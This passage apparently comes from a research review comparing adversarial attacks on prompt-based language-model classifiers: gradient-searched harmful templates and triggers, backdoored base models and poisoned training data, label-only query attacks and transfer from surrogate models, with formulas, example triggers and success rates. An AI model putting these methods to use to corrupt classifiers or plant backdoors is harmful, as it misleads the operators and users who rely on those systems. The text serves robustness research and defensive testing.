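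The last omission is the number of queries. Papernot and colleagues already warned that a large number makes an attacker easy to detect, and each query may also cost money. A FlipJev search of 2,000 queries on one email takes around two minutes and costs about ten cents, so the price is hardly an obstacle. Having the account blocked after fifty similar requests would be a much bigger obstacle.

Pham and Le (2025) call their attack, *PARASITE*, strictly black-box, but they leave unclear whether it needs the model's probabilities or only its answers. The attack builds system prompts that make a model answer one chosen question wrongly and other questions normally, for an attacker who would publish them on a prompt-sharing site. In the first stage, another language model rewrites the prompt, and the attack uses only whether each answer passes or fails. In the second, the attack makes small changes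 such as typing errors and keeps those that reduce a loss. Pham and Le define this loss with the logarithm of the probability of the desired answer, which would require access to probabilities, but they also write that they approximate it through "discrete output scores", which could be computed from the answers alone.

### Seven attacks side by side

The table separates what "black-box" and "white-box" run together. The last column counts queries to the victim.

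| Attack | Read access | Write access | Attacker's data | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | Weights and gradients of the base model | Weights of the base model, then the input | 30,000 unlabelled sentences | None to plant the backdoor; up to 6 triggers tried per text |
| AToP | Weights and gradients of the base model | Input | 512 unlabelled examples per trigger | None in the search; up to 3 triggers tried per text |
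| PromptAttack | Weights and gradients of the victim | Template and verbalizer | 24,000 labelled texts, or 100 per class | Unlimited, on the attacker's own copy |
| COVER | Label | Template, separately for each text | True class of each attacked text | 494 to 10,624, depending on model and data set |
| TrojLLM | Class probabilities, or label in one variant | Input, and optionally the template | 16 labelled texts per class | No total in the main paper |
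| PARASITE | Answers, possibly with probabilities | System prompt | 10 wordings of the target question, 20 other questions | No total; about $2 per target question |
| FlipJev | Probability of every option | Input | 1 document with a known answer, or 10 for a universal suffix | About 2,000 per document, or 50,000 for a universal suffix |

The query figures are hard to compare. FlipJev's are budgets for finding one piece of text. Tan and colleagues don't say whether theirs cover one text or a whole test set, but a test set seems more likely, since the search makes 30 iterations per text. AToP and BToP seem to need almost no queries, but their success rates count a text as misclassified if any trigger in the set works. A real attacker would have to either see the label after each try or use one trigger and accept a lower success rate.

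Of the attacks here, only COVER both edits the template and clearly needs nothing beyond labels in its standard form, but it has to query the live classifier again for each new text. FlipJev needs tens of thousands of probabilities to find its universal suffix, but the attacker can then paste the suffix into new documents without seeing any output.

Xue and colleagues compare TrojLLM with BToP, PromptAttack and two backdoor attacks on learned vectors, PPT and BadPrompt, in a table with seven columns of ticks. TrojLLM is the only attack with a tick under "black-box" and the only one with a tick in every column. The black-box column is correct, since the other four attacks use gradients. But a single tick covers both versions of TrojLLM, with and without probabilities, and there is no column for write access, so the table doesn't show which attacks require control of the model's training and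 which require only a prompt.

The "few-shot" column is more misleading. PromptAttack gets a tick for its 100 examples per class, while BToP gets none because it needs a lot of training data. Those data are ordinary unlabelled sentences that anyone can download, and the classifiers BToP attacked were themselves few-shot, mostly with 16 examples per class.

Xue and colleagues' comparison omits AToP, although it comes from the same paper as BToP. With AToP included, TrojLLM would not be the only attack with a tick under "transferable", because triggers that AToP found on RoBERTa also worked, though less reliably, on classifiers built from BERT. The comparison also omits COVER, which would have been the second attack with a tick under "black-box". COVER doesn't contradict Xue and colleagues' claim to have the only black-box backdoor attack on text prompts, because its altered templates contain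 no backdoor.

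## How white-box attacks use gradients to build a harmful template

A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 1,024 entries in RoBERTa-large. The model can also process lists that match no word, such as the midpoint between the embeddings of "quite" and "little". An attacker with the weights can therefore calculate how the prediction would change if an embedding moved slightly, and use the result to estimate the effect of substituting a different word.

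### The replacement formula

The attacker wants to raise the loss, L = −log P(y* | T(x)), where y* is the true class. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the true class a probability near 1. With two classes, the prediction becomes wrong once L passes log 2, about 0.69.

Hold the review and the rest of the template fixed, and treat L as a function of one template word's embedding, e. The gradient ∇L(e) lists how fast the loss rises with each number in e. Now take a candidate replacement with embedding e′ and imagine moving in a straight line from e to e′ as t goes from 0 to 1:

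φ(t) = L(e + t(e′ − e))

By the chain rule, the slope of φ at the start is (e′ − e) · ∇L(e). If the slope stayed the same all the way, the loss would change by exactly that amount. This gives the first-order estimate, also known as a Taylor approximation:

L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L(e)

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The attacker runs the model forward to get the prediction and backward to get the gradient, then computes only one dot product per candidate. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack that plants misleading documents where a language model will retrieve them, still uses this estimate to avoid running the model once for every word in the vocabulary.

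The term e · ∇L(e) is the same for every candidate at a given position, so an attacker who only wants to rank candidates can drop it and compute e′ · ∇L(e), as Shi and colleagues do in PromptAttack. This shorter score doesn't show whether the best candidate would hurt the classifier more than the current word does, so the attacker has to check that separately.

### Three candidate words

Suppose the template is "The sentiment is quite [MASK]", embeddings have only two numbers, and "quite" sits at (1, 1). Let u and v be the changes in the first and second number, and suppose the loss on a favorable review is

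L = 0.3 + 0.6u − 0.2u² + 0.1v

With "quite" in place, L is 0.3 and the positive class has a probability of 0.74. The gradient there is (0.6, 0.1). The attacker considers three replacements.

| Word | Embedding | Change (u, v) | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss | P(positive) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very" | (0.5, 2) | (−0.5, 1) | −0.20 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| "little" | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | +0.70 | +0.50 | 0.45 |
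| "Tuesday" | (4, 1) | (3, 0) | +1.80 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The estimate correctly predicts that replacing "quite" with "very" would help the classifier and that replacing it with "little" would hurt it. But it ranks "Tuesday" as the most harmful replacement, and "Tuesday" has no effect. Halfway between the embeddings of "quite" and "Tuesday", the loss reaches 0.75, which would be enough to flip the label, but the attacker can't use that point because no word is there. By "Tuesday", the loss has fallen back to 0.3.

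The remedy is to shortlist candidates with the estimate, then test them on the real model. In this example, testing the top two candidates finds the word "little".

### How far to trust the ranking

In the toy case, the estimate fails for the word farthest from the current one. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in real models. It used the formula to search for glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model can't repeat correctly. The search considered only the 32 tokens nearest the current one, and it generally found fewer glitch tokens when that neighborhood was widened.

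A template attacker usually searches the whole vocabulary, so some of the estimates will be bad. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compares the estimated ranking of words with their true ranking and finds most of the good candidates near the top. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) looked more closely at the top of the estimated ranking while searching for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Among candidates drawn from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although large improvements were more common at the highest ranks.

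These two results are compatible. The formula separates promising candidates from the rest of the vocabulary well, but its ranking of those candidates is much less reliable. An attacker should therefore test many of them instead of taking the first.

### From flipped letters to searched templates

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate as an attack on text classifiers. Its main target was a news classifier that read text character by character, and the attack replaced single characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report about Soweto changed the prediction from world news (57%) to science and technology (95%). To combine several changes, the attack used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. Without gradients, an exact version would have to query the classifier for every character in the alphabet at every position.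 For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, that is 14,000 queries for each partial solution at each step.

Replacing whole words was harder, because a new word can change what the text means. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a replacement only if it had a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they left common function words unchanged. Under these limits, they could change the classifier's label for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

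The next step was to find one string that works on many texts. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, averaged the gradient over a batch of reviews before applying the formula. They started with "the the the" in front of every review and replaced the words repeatedly until they had "zoning tapping fiennes". This trigger lowered the accuracy of an older type of neural network on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They had excluded sentiment words, because the search could otherwise have put "awful" in front of every review. They also found that testing several of the top candidates on the model, instead of just taking the first, greatly improved the results.

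Shin and colleagues used the same estimate to search for AutoPrompt's helpful templates. In each round, they used one batch of texts to estimate the effect of every word and another to test the shortlist. Finally, they chose the template that did best on development data, labelled texts kept apart from the search and the final test. For film reviews, trying different settings took two days on eight graphics cards.

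PromptAttack uses most of AutoPrompt's method for the opposite aim. For AutoPrompt, Shin and colleagues select the words with the highest estimated increase in the right answer's probability, while for PromptAttack, Shi and colleagues select those with the lowest. Xu and colleagues used the same formula on a public model to find AToP's input triggers. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, also trace GCG to small modifications of AutoPrompt. GCG is a 2023 attack that adds a string to a harmful request so that a chatbot complies.

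Gradients can also guide a search without estimating the effect of each word swap. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) describes an attack that assigns a probability to every possible word at each position. Probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can adjust them directly with gradients and then use them to sample texts.

### How PromptAttack builds a template

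Two attacks are called PromptAttack. This section discusses the 2022 attack by Shi and colleagues. The other, from *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2024), prompts a large language model to rewrite a text so that the model itself will misclassify it. It changes the input rather than the template and uses no gradients.

To build the verbalizer, the attacker first trains a simple classifier to predict the label from h, the numbers that the model computes at the gap. The classifier learns which directions in h indicate a positive or a negative review. The attacker then feeds it the output embedding of each vocabulary word in place of h and keeps the three highest-scoring words for each class. This step comes from AutoPrompt. For RoBERTa-large, it again produced "marvelous" and "philanthrop" as positive words, and the negative words were "worse", "incompetence" and "Worse".

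The template consists of the review, five trigger tokens and the gap. A token is a word or part of a word, and all five trigger tokens start as [MASK]. Shi and colleagues use the gradient formula to select 100 candidate tokens, then try three ways of combining them.

Random replacement picks one of the five positions at random, tries all 100 candidates there, and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy on the training texts. It then repeats this for another random position. Because some positions may never be picked, the finished template can still contain a [MASK]. Shi and colleagues noticed this mainly when they had few examples.

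Beam search avoids this by filling the positions from left to right. It tries every candidate in the first position and keeps the few most harmful. It then extends each with every candidate for the second position, and continues the same way through the fifth.

The third method is meant to produce a more natural-looking template. Shi and colleagues train GPT-2, a text-generating model, on the training reviews. They give it each of the 100 candidates as a first word, let it write the rest, and keep the most harmful template. The gradient influences only the first word.

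### What the templates did to accuracy

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB and on summaries of Amazon reviews of video games. They don't describe tuning the victim models, which seem to be the pre-trained models with their original weights. The table shows the models' accuracy with a helpful template found by AutoPrompt and with the two main versions of the attack.

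| Data and model | AutoPrompt (%) | Random replacement (%) | Beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **24,000 training texts** | | | |
| SST-2, BERT-base | 82.30 | 44.61 | 49.08 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa-base | 85.44 | 46.90 | 44.03 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa-large | 89.79 | 42.43 | 33.02 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa-large | 84.45 | 43.23 | 49.69 |
| Amazon, RoBERTa-large | 87.23 | 42.00 | 46.9 |
| **100 training texts per class** | | | |
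| SST-2, RoBERTa-large | 73.97 | 46.69 | 46.22 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa-large | 69.98 | 46.67 | 48.85 |
| Amazon, RoBERTa-large | 70.69 | 43.47 | 45.70 |

Half of the test texts are positive and half negative, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Most of the attacked classifiers score a little below that, because their templates have destroyed nearly all the useful information in the predictions without reversing them. The exception is beam search on SST-2, where the classifier scores 33.02%. It still distinguishes positive from negative reviews to some extent, but tends to give the opposite answer.

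Shi and colleagues report an attack success rate of 56.77%, which is the drop in accuracy from 89.79% to 33.02%. The success rate as defined for other attacks would be a different number.

They also compared how natural the templates look, using perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity means more ordinary text. These results are for SST-2 and RoBERTa-large.

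| Method | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Trigger tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1,506 | 33.02 | whereas Hammer'' effectiveness Ctrl |
| Random replacement | 145 | 42.43 | Cue imperfect packets perfume Ner |
| GPT-2 | 77 | 49.08 | convenience, series disgusting unfortunate disable |

More natural templates do less harm. Even the GPT-2 version would hardly fool a human reader, and the model's accuracy with it is almost exactly what it would get by always giving the same answer. The words "disgusting" and "unfortunate" may push every review toward the negative class. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words to avoid this kind of shortcut.

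### A generous starting point and a favorable finish

The size of these drops depends on the baseline, which is a template that a program had already optimized for accuracy. Random replacement lowers BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by 38 points from that baseline. Shin and colleagues measured only 63.2% for BERT with their manual template, so an operator who had written the template by hand would have lost about 19 points. For RoBERTa-large, the manual template scored 85.2%, so the drop to 33.02% would be 52 points instead of 57. These comparisons are rough because the manual template also used different label words.

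With 100 examples per class, the baseline instead makes the drop in accuracy look too small. AutoPrompt's search found a template that gives RoBERTa-large only 73.97% accuracy on SST-2, while the manual template gives 85.2% without any examples. The drop to 46.22% is 28 points from AutoPrompt's template but would be 39 points from the manual one.

Random replacement has a more serious flaw. Shi and colleagues measure each new template's accuracy on the test set and finally choose the template with the lowest, so the reported figure is partly luck. If fifty templates all made the model guess at random on 1,000 texts, the worst would be expected to score about 46%. Several random-replacement results are no lower than this, including all but one of the few-shot results in the table. Shin and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate development data. For beam search, Shi and colleagues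 describe choosing templates by training accuracy at each step, so the 33.02% is probably sounder. It is also too low for luck to explain.

They also don't report accuracy with five arbitrary words in the same positions. An untuned model depends heavily on its template, so arbitrary words might bring its accuracy close to 50% without any search. That comparison would have shown how much of the damage comes from the attack.

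### How much of the work the gradient does

Using a gradient to shortlist candidates reduces the computation, but the search still takes many model evaluations. If the attacker scores all 100 shortlisted candidates on all 24,000 training texts, one round of random replacement takes 2.4 million evaluations. Without the shortlist, a vocabulary of 50,000 would raise that to 1.2 billion. Beam search that keeps two templates at each step, as in the example Shi and colleagues draw, would test 900 templates in total and need 21.6 million evaluations. With 100 examples per class, a round of random replacement with the shortlist needs only 20,000 evaluations, which a black-box attacker could conceivably run too.

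That attacker could also carry out the whole second stage, which compares templates by their accuracy on labelled texts and so needs only predicted labels from the model. PromptAttack uses white-box access only to choose the verbalizer and the 100 candidates. An attacker without the weights could keep the operator's verbalizer and start from 100 random words or 100 gloomy ones. Shi and colleagues don't test this, so their results show that a search with gradients can find harmful templates, but not that the gradients are necessary.

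Other studies give only indirect evidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues found their gradient attack much more damaging than a black-box one, but the black-box attack only made random character changes. Cardoso and colleagues compared GCG with BEAST, a search that uses no gradients and tries words to which the model assigns a high probability of coming next. Across 486 internal features of Gemma, GCG found the text that activated the feature more strongly in 56.4% of cases, and BEAST did in 43.6%. The gradient's advantage was therefore small when the alternative was a guided search instead of random changes. However, activating a feature is a different task from breaking a classifier, and BEAST still needed access to the feature's activation inside the model.

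## Are white-box attacks less practical? The argument and the objections

Researchers who build black-box attacks often argue that real attackers can't get the gradients that would help them. Tan and colleagues write that black-box attacks on prompt-based learning "can generate more serious security concerns in practices". Xue and colleagues call TrojLLM's setting more realistic because GPT-4 and many other models run on servers that may reveal neither gradients nor word embeddings. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe white-box attacks as "highly idealistic and impractical in most real-world scenarios".

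None of them sets out every step, but the full argument would run like this:

1. Deployed classifiers return only their outputs.
2. To compute a useful gradient, an attacker needs the weights of the tuned model.
3. Gradient searches produce unreadable templates that are easy to spot.
4. Attacks without gradients succeed often enough.
5. Black-box attacks are therefore the more realistic threat.

The argument concerns only what the attacker can see. White-box and black-box template attacks also require someone to change the template, which is no easier in a black-box attack.

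### Do deployed classifiers return only outputs?

Outsiders usually see only a model's outputs. Even a firm that runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, normally sends users just a label. But if the firm uses the model unchanged and adds only an instruction, an attacker who identifies the model and guesses the instruction can download the same weights and compute the gradients exactly.

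A template attacker may already have access to the firm's server. Someone who can edit the template there can often copy the model too. If the firm instead sends its prompts to a closed commercial model, the same attacker can change the prompt but can't see the weights.

Open weights are common enough for white-box attacks to matter. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning a public model as the prevailing way to build applications, and mentions customer service and document processing among the uses of Meta's Llama 3. Open typed decision models appeared in 2026, within weeks of the commercial Jev, according to *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that one of them had more than 900 downloads in a month, though downloads don't show how many firms deployed it.

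The models COVER attacks, tuned copies of BERT and RoBERTa, are open too. If the tuned classifier itself is "publicly released", as Tan and colleagues' description implies, an attacker could download it and compute its gradients. The experiments show that COVER works without gradients, but on models whose gradients an attacker could have obtained.

### A public base and a private copy

AToP can attack a model that a firm has tuned from a public one, even if the firm keeps the tuned weights private. It uses the gradients of the public base model, here RoBERTa-large. The attacker has none of the victim's data, so Xu and colleagues search with text from Wikipedia.

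The attack exploits the way prompt-based fine-tuning works. The tuned classifier still answers by filling a gap, and a few examples change the model only a little. Words that spoil the base model's guess at a gap may therefore spoil the classifier's as well. To find each trigger, Xu and colleagues take 512 passages, hide one word in each and insert a trigger t near the gap. They then search for the trigger that minimizes

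L(t) = (1/N) Σ log P(y | x, t)

where N is the number of passages, x is a passage with its gap and y is the hidden word. A low value means that the model rarely recovers the right word. The search starts from random tokens, uses the first-order gradient estimate to choose replacements, and keeps the five best triggers at each step. To imitate a template, Xu and colleagues place the gap near the start or end of the passage, with the trigger at most four words away.

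Many of the resulting triggers look like scraps of a web page, such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues think the model learned spurious associations from page code left in its training text. In one example, a classifier correctly labels a report of Barack Obama's resignation as fake, but labels it real when "Videos Loading Replay" comes before it.

AToP counts as an attack on the input, but its results also apply to templates. When the template follows the text, the trigger goes between the text and "It was [MASK]". The model would receive the same string if someone had added the trigger to the template.

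Xu and colleagues tested the triggers on six tasks with four templates each. They tuned the classifiers on 16 examples per class, or 64 for the harder tasks of detecting fake reviews and fake news. The table shows success rates for triggers matched to the position of the gap and for random words. For all figures, a text counts as misclassified if any of three triggers works.

| Success rate (%) | Fake reviews | Fake news | Hate speech | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | Average |
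|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuned from RoBERTa-large** | | | | | | | |
| Random, three words | 15.8 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 11.9 | 4.0 | 12.4 |
| AToP, three tokens | 34.7 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 27.4 | 33.4 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Random, five words | 17.7 | 12.8 | 29.2 | 8.1 | 33.0 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| AToP, five tokens | 36.0 | 61.8 | 51.1 | 43.7 | 62.6 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| **Tuned from BERT-large** | | | | | | | |
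| AToP, three tokens | 28.1 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 21.8 | 57.3 | 30.5 | 38.7 |
| AToP, five tokens | 38.3 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 18.6 | 49.4 | 45.9 | 41.3 |

The best set reaches an average of 49.9%, about 32 points above random words of the same length. That is a large effect for an attacker who has never seen the classifier, but it is uneven. On SST-2, random words alone change a third of the correct predictions, and on AG News the 43.9% result has a spread of ±38.3 points across templates.

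The triggers also work on BERT-large, although the search used only RoBERTa-large. Compared with its results on RoBERTa, the five-token set loses about nine points on average, while the three-token set does slightly better. But Xu and colleagues report no random-word results for BERT, so some of this success may come from BERT's sensitivity to any inserted words.

### When the base model stops being a good guide

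The same approach almost completely fails against classifiers with a separate head. The head takes the model's summary of the text as input, so Xu and colleagues searched for triggers that change the summary as much as possible. Five-token triggers had an average success rate of 9.3%, compared with 7.0% for random words, and three-token triggers did slightly worse than random ones. The triggers barely changed the summary, whereas fine-tuning changed it drastically, so the base model's summaries were a poor indication of the finished classifier's.

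Tuning prompt-based classifiers on more examples also makes AToP's triggers less effective against them. The triggers are less effective with manual templates than with empty ones, which contain only the text and the mask token. Whether the mask token comes before or after the text makes no clear difference.

Prompt-based tuning works with few examples because it stays close to the model's pre-training. This closeness also makes the public base model useful to an attacker as a surrogate for the tuned model. Firms with only a few labelled examples therefore benefit most from a template, but they are also the most vulnerable to attacks developed on a surrogate.

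### BToP: when the attacker supplies the base

BToP's attacker doesn't need to find the victim's base model, because the victim downloads it from the attacker. Xu and colleagues continue training RoBERTa-large on 30,000 sentences, adding a second loss to the usual masked-word loss. The second loss trains the model to produce a fixed vector at the masked word whenever one of six rare tokens, such as "cf", appears. The attacker doesn't know the victim's classes, so Xu and colleagues make each pair of vectors either opposite or at right angles, which makes it more likely that at least one trigger will lead to each class after the victim tunes the model.

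The backdoor triggers succeeded 99.5% of the time on average across the six tasks, and the backdoored model was about as accurate as a clean model on ordinary text. Unlike AToP's triggers, the backdoor triggers remained effective when the victim tuned on as many as 128 examples per class. Because the attacker trains the model and so has access to its gradients, the difficulty is getting someone to use the tampered model.

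Wang, Zhu and colleagues recently planted a similar backdoor in NanoJev, a small open decision model. When they corrupted 5% of the training records, the trigger "james bond" produced the attacker's answer in 89% or 98% of cases, depending on the training method. Accuracy on clean inputs rose from 84% to between 92% and 94%, because the same training also taught the model its tasks. A firm comparing models might therefore prefer the tampered one. Unlike BToP's attacker, however, this one knows the task in advance.

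### Are gradient-built triggers easy to spot?

A simple filter catches many of AToP's triggers. Xu and colleagues use GPT-2 to measure a text's perplexity, then remove any word whose absence lowers it. On SST-2, this reduces the success rate of the five-token triggers from 62.6% to 14.4% and accuracy by 2.5 points. On hate speech, the success rate falls from 51.1% to 17.9% and accuracy drops by 5 points. The filter is much less effective against BToP, which still succeeds 79.7% of the time on SST-2 and 87.9% on hate speech.

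Gradient-based attacks can also produce text that reads more naturally. *LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) adds a second term to AToP's objective that rewards tokens likely to follow one another. The weight on this term sets the balance between harm and naturalness, and a weight of zero gives AToP. With five tokens and the best weight for each task, LinkPrompt's success rate exceeded 70% on all six tasks and came close to 100% on three. These figures are on the high side, because an attacker who never sees the victim's answers couldn't choose the weight by its results.

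ChatGPT judged texts with LinkPrompt's triggers more natural than those with AToP's in 52% to 93% of comparisons, depending on the task and the trigger length. But a trigger can be more natural than AToP's and still be unnatural. One LinkPrompt trigger is "Related Articles Sega Console Controller", and Xu and Wang acknowledge that people still find the triggers unnatural.

Xu and Wang also tried a similar perplexity filter, which removes a word only if the effect on perplexity passes a threshold. On SST-2, it lowered accuracy by 9.8 points, and AToP's five-token triggers still succeeded 41.6% of the time, while LinkPrompt's averaged 54.8%. The filter's value depends on how the operator sets it up, and Xu and colleagues' result may be a favorable case.

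Both white-box and black-box attacks can produce odd wording. COVER can turn a template into "sad The sentiment is [MASK] sad", and FlipJev's search sometimes inserts random strings. How odd the wording is depends on whether the search penalizes strange text, which either kind of search can do. Penalizing it may weaken the attack, since the more natural templates in the white-box PromptAttack study did less harm. Natural wording is also as easy to detect as gibberish when the altered template is compared with the original.

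### Do attacks without gradients succeed well enough?

COVER changes most of the predictions it attacks on most of its data sets, so gradients are not essential. But Tan and colleagues compare it only with two other black-box methods. Their results don't show how much better an attacker with gradients would do against the same classifiers.

Practicality also depends on how many queries an attack needs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues dismiss white-box attacks as impractical, but they also point out that query limits and detection can stop attacks that send many queries to the victim. An AToP attacker does the whole search on the public model and then tries at most three triggers on each text. In this respect, the gradient attack is more practical than COVER, which needs hundreds or thousands of queries.

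SEP-Attack uses surrogate models but not their gradients. It gives a text to several classifiers the attacker holds and replaces words with synonyms that lower the classifiers' combined confidence in the right answer. It repeats this, weighting the classifiers differently each time, then selects the candidates that seem most likely to fool an unfamiliar model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested it on commercial services from Alibaba and Google, and report a higher success rate than earlier attacks of this kind. An attacker can therefore benefit from holding a model's weights without computing a gradient.

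### How far surrogates reach

Defenders of the practicality argument can reply that many commercial models have no public base. Liu and colleagues note in the FlipJev study that Jev, for example, exposes no weights, logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) or tokenizer. An attacker must then use an unrelated surrogate. A different tokenizer is itself a problem, because it may split the trigger into different units from those the attacker optimized.

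Evidence from attacks that make chatbots comply with harmful requests supports this reply, but only for unrelated models. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that triggers optimized on one group of models transfer inconsistently to others. They transferred especially poorly to Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, whose developers had tuned them for safety using preference data. Optimizing the triggers on such models didn't make transfer reliable either.

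Tan, Wen and colleagues optimized attack prompts on several public models and tested them on five tuned versions of each. The prompts worked best on tuned versions of the model they were optimized on. Both results can be true, because a tuned copy inherits many of its base model's weaknesses, while an unrelated model may have different ones. Neither study tests template attacks, but AToP found that classifiers also inherit weaknesses from their base models.

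Attacks on typed decision models also transfer unevenly. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested five other models on texts altered to fool Jev. On SST-2, the attacks' success rate after a check on the altered texts' meaning was 73.5% on Jev and 16.7% to 38.8% on the others. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it was 64.1% on Jev and 23.5% to 62.5% on the others.

Hu and colleagues developed attacks on Jev, tried the same texts on eight open models, and found that transfer depends on the kind of alteration. Small changes to characters, words and sentences flipped 13.4% of Jev's correct decisions but only 6% to 12% of the other models'. Added background, opinions and flawed arguments flipped 67.5% of Jev's and 54% to 91% of the others'. A bad argument can mislead any model that follows its meaning, but a misspelling may exploit a quirk of one model. AToP's scraps of web pages seem more like misspellings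 than arguments, so they may transfer poorly to unrelated current models. This is an inference, because Hu and colleagues used no gradients and never edited the instructions in the developer's question.

Two results on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered only as a service, look more favorable to surrogates. Triggers that Xu and Wang found on RoBERTa-large changed 23.8% of GPT-3.5's correct predictions on SST-2 and 64.2% on fake news. But GPT-3.5's accuracy on fake news was only 54.9% before the attack, barely better than guessing, so many of those predictions were probably easy to change. Xu and Wang also give no random-word results for GPT-3.5.

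In the other result, Wang, Zhu and colleagues attacked Jev, a closed model, with suffixes they found by searching on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, an open model, without any feedback from Jev. A language model proposed candidate suffixes, and the search scored them by their fluency and by the probability Qwen gave to the chosen wrong answer. The suffixes made Jev give that answer in 100% of cases on two customer-support tasks and 97% on a third. Liu and colleagues object that such a suffix states a new request from the user, which can change the correct answer. If a message now asks to cancel a subscription, a model that reports a cancellation request is correct. The result still shows that text written with an open model can change a closed model's answers, but it is weak evidence that adversarial weaknesses transfer between models.

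### A defender already has the weights

An operator that runs its classifier's model itself has the weights, so it can test the classifier with any method, including white-box attacks, whether or not an outsider could compute gradients. Liu, Zhang and colleagues accept that white-box attacks remain valuable for internal testing and model sharing.

A white-box test is also a safer basis for judging robustness, because the attacker may know more than the operator expects. A failed COVER search shows only that its ten rules produced no successful attack in a limited number of tries. A gradient search explores far more wordings, although it is approximate and can also miss harmful ones. The operator should therefore run both and judge robustness by the worse result. A firm that uses a closed commercial model cannot run a white-box test on it and must rely on queries or surrogates, as an outside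 attacker would.

### Which deployments hide the gradients?

The argument that white-box attacks are less practical holds for only some deployments. In the table, the attacker is an outsider who knows which public model, if any, the classifier uses.

| Deployment | Access to gradients | Usefulness to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Public model used unchanged, or tuned model with published weights | Direct | Exact if the attacker knows the prompt |
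| Private copy of a public model, tuned through a template on few examples | Indirect, through the base | AToP averages 49.9%, against 17.7% for random words |
| Private copy of a public model with a separate head | Indirect, through the base | Little: 9.3%, against 7.0% for random words |
| Closed model with no public base | None for the model itself; unrelated surrogates only | Uneven, and weak for small changes in wording |

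The last case is the only one in which the attacker cannot get gradients from either the victim or a closely related model. Attacks that query the model then have a clear advantage if the service allows enough queries. The few-shot classifiers that COVER attacks belong in the first row if their owner publishes the tuned weights and in the second if not. A service that returns only labels does not by itself make gradient attacks on these classifiers impractical.

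## COVER: attacking a manual template with predicted labels alone

An attacker without gradients cannot shortlist harmful words as PromptAttack does, and comparing templates by how much they lower accuracy takes a full batch of queries for each one. COVER, which Tan and colleagues designed for an attacker who sees only labels, replaces the shortlist with ten hand-written rules for damaging a template, and the comparison with a running record of the damaged templates that have already worked.

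### Searching without a score

A classifier's label normally changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary, which separates inputs that the classifier puts in different classes. A label-only attack therefore has to search in a narrow region around the boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains.

Many attacks on input texts manage with predicted labels alone by starting from a text that the classifier already gets wrong. *HQA-Attack* (Liu and Zhang, 2024) first changes words at random until the classifier makes a mistake. It then restores as many of the original words as it can while the mistake persists, and replaces the remaining changes with closer synonyms. At each step the attacker only needs to know whether the classifier is still wrong, which the label shows.

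Other attacks use more queries. *LBA* (2026) describes some that evolve a population of altered texts with a genetic algorithm and others that estimate a gradient from labels. LBA's own attack samples from the possible alterations instead of improving a single alteration step by step.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead and searches for a small set of words that keeps the predicted label from changing. To test a set, it keeps those words, randomly masks others and counts how often the label stays the same. In the film review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not quite enough to preserve the label, but keeping "great" and "character" was. The attack then replaces the words in the set with near-synonyms. To save queries, it treats the choice of set as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a limited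 number of tries must be divided among options whose value is unknown.

With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack changed 30.6% of BERT's labels on SST-2, while seven older label-only attacks changed between 17.8% and 27.2%. PivotAttack also changed 54.6% of the labels from Gemma 3, a recent Google model that Liang and colleagues used without tuning. Its careful choice of words explains only part of its success. When Liang and colleagues chose the words at random in an attack on an older type of neural network, the success rate on another set of film reviews fell only from 50.6% to 46%. Choosing words at random is not much worse at such small budgets, which makes COVER's reliance on random edits look less crude.

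Attacking a template is also easier than attacking a review. An edited review has to keep its original meaning, so most of HQA-Attack's procedure goes toward restoring meaning lost in its own edits. COVER can change the template by any amount and can stop at the first wrong label.

The second advantage is that a template attacker can reuse successes. *TextHacker* (2022) criticizes earlier label-only attacks for using labels only to check candidates, without learning anything more about the victim. TextHacker draws on the history of its own attack, and Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*, use past results and a statistical test to avoid unnecessary queries. Such a history is of limited use in attacks on input texts, because the word that a synonym replaced in one review may not appear in the next. The template is the same around every review, so COVER can try a damaged template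 again unchanged.

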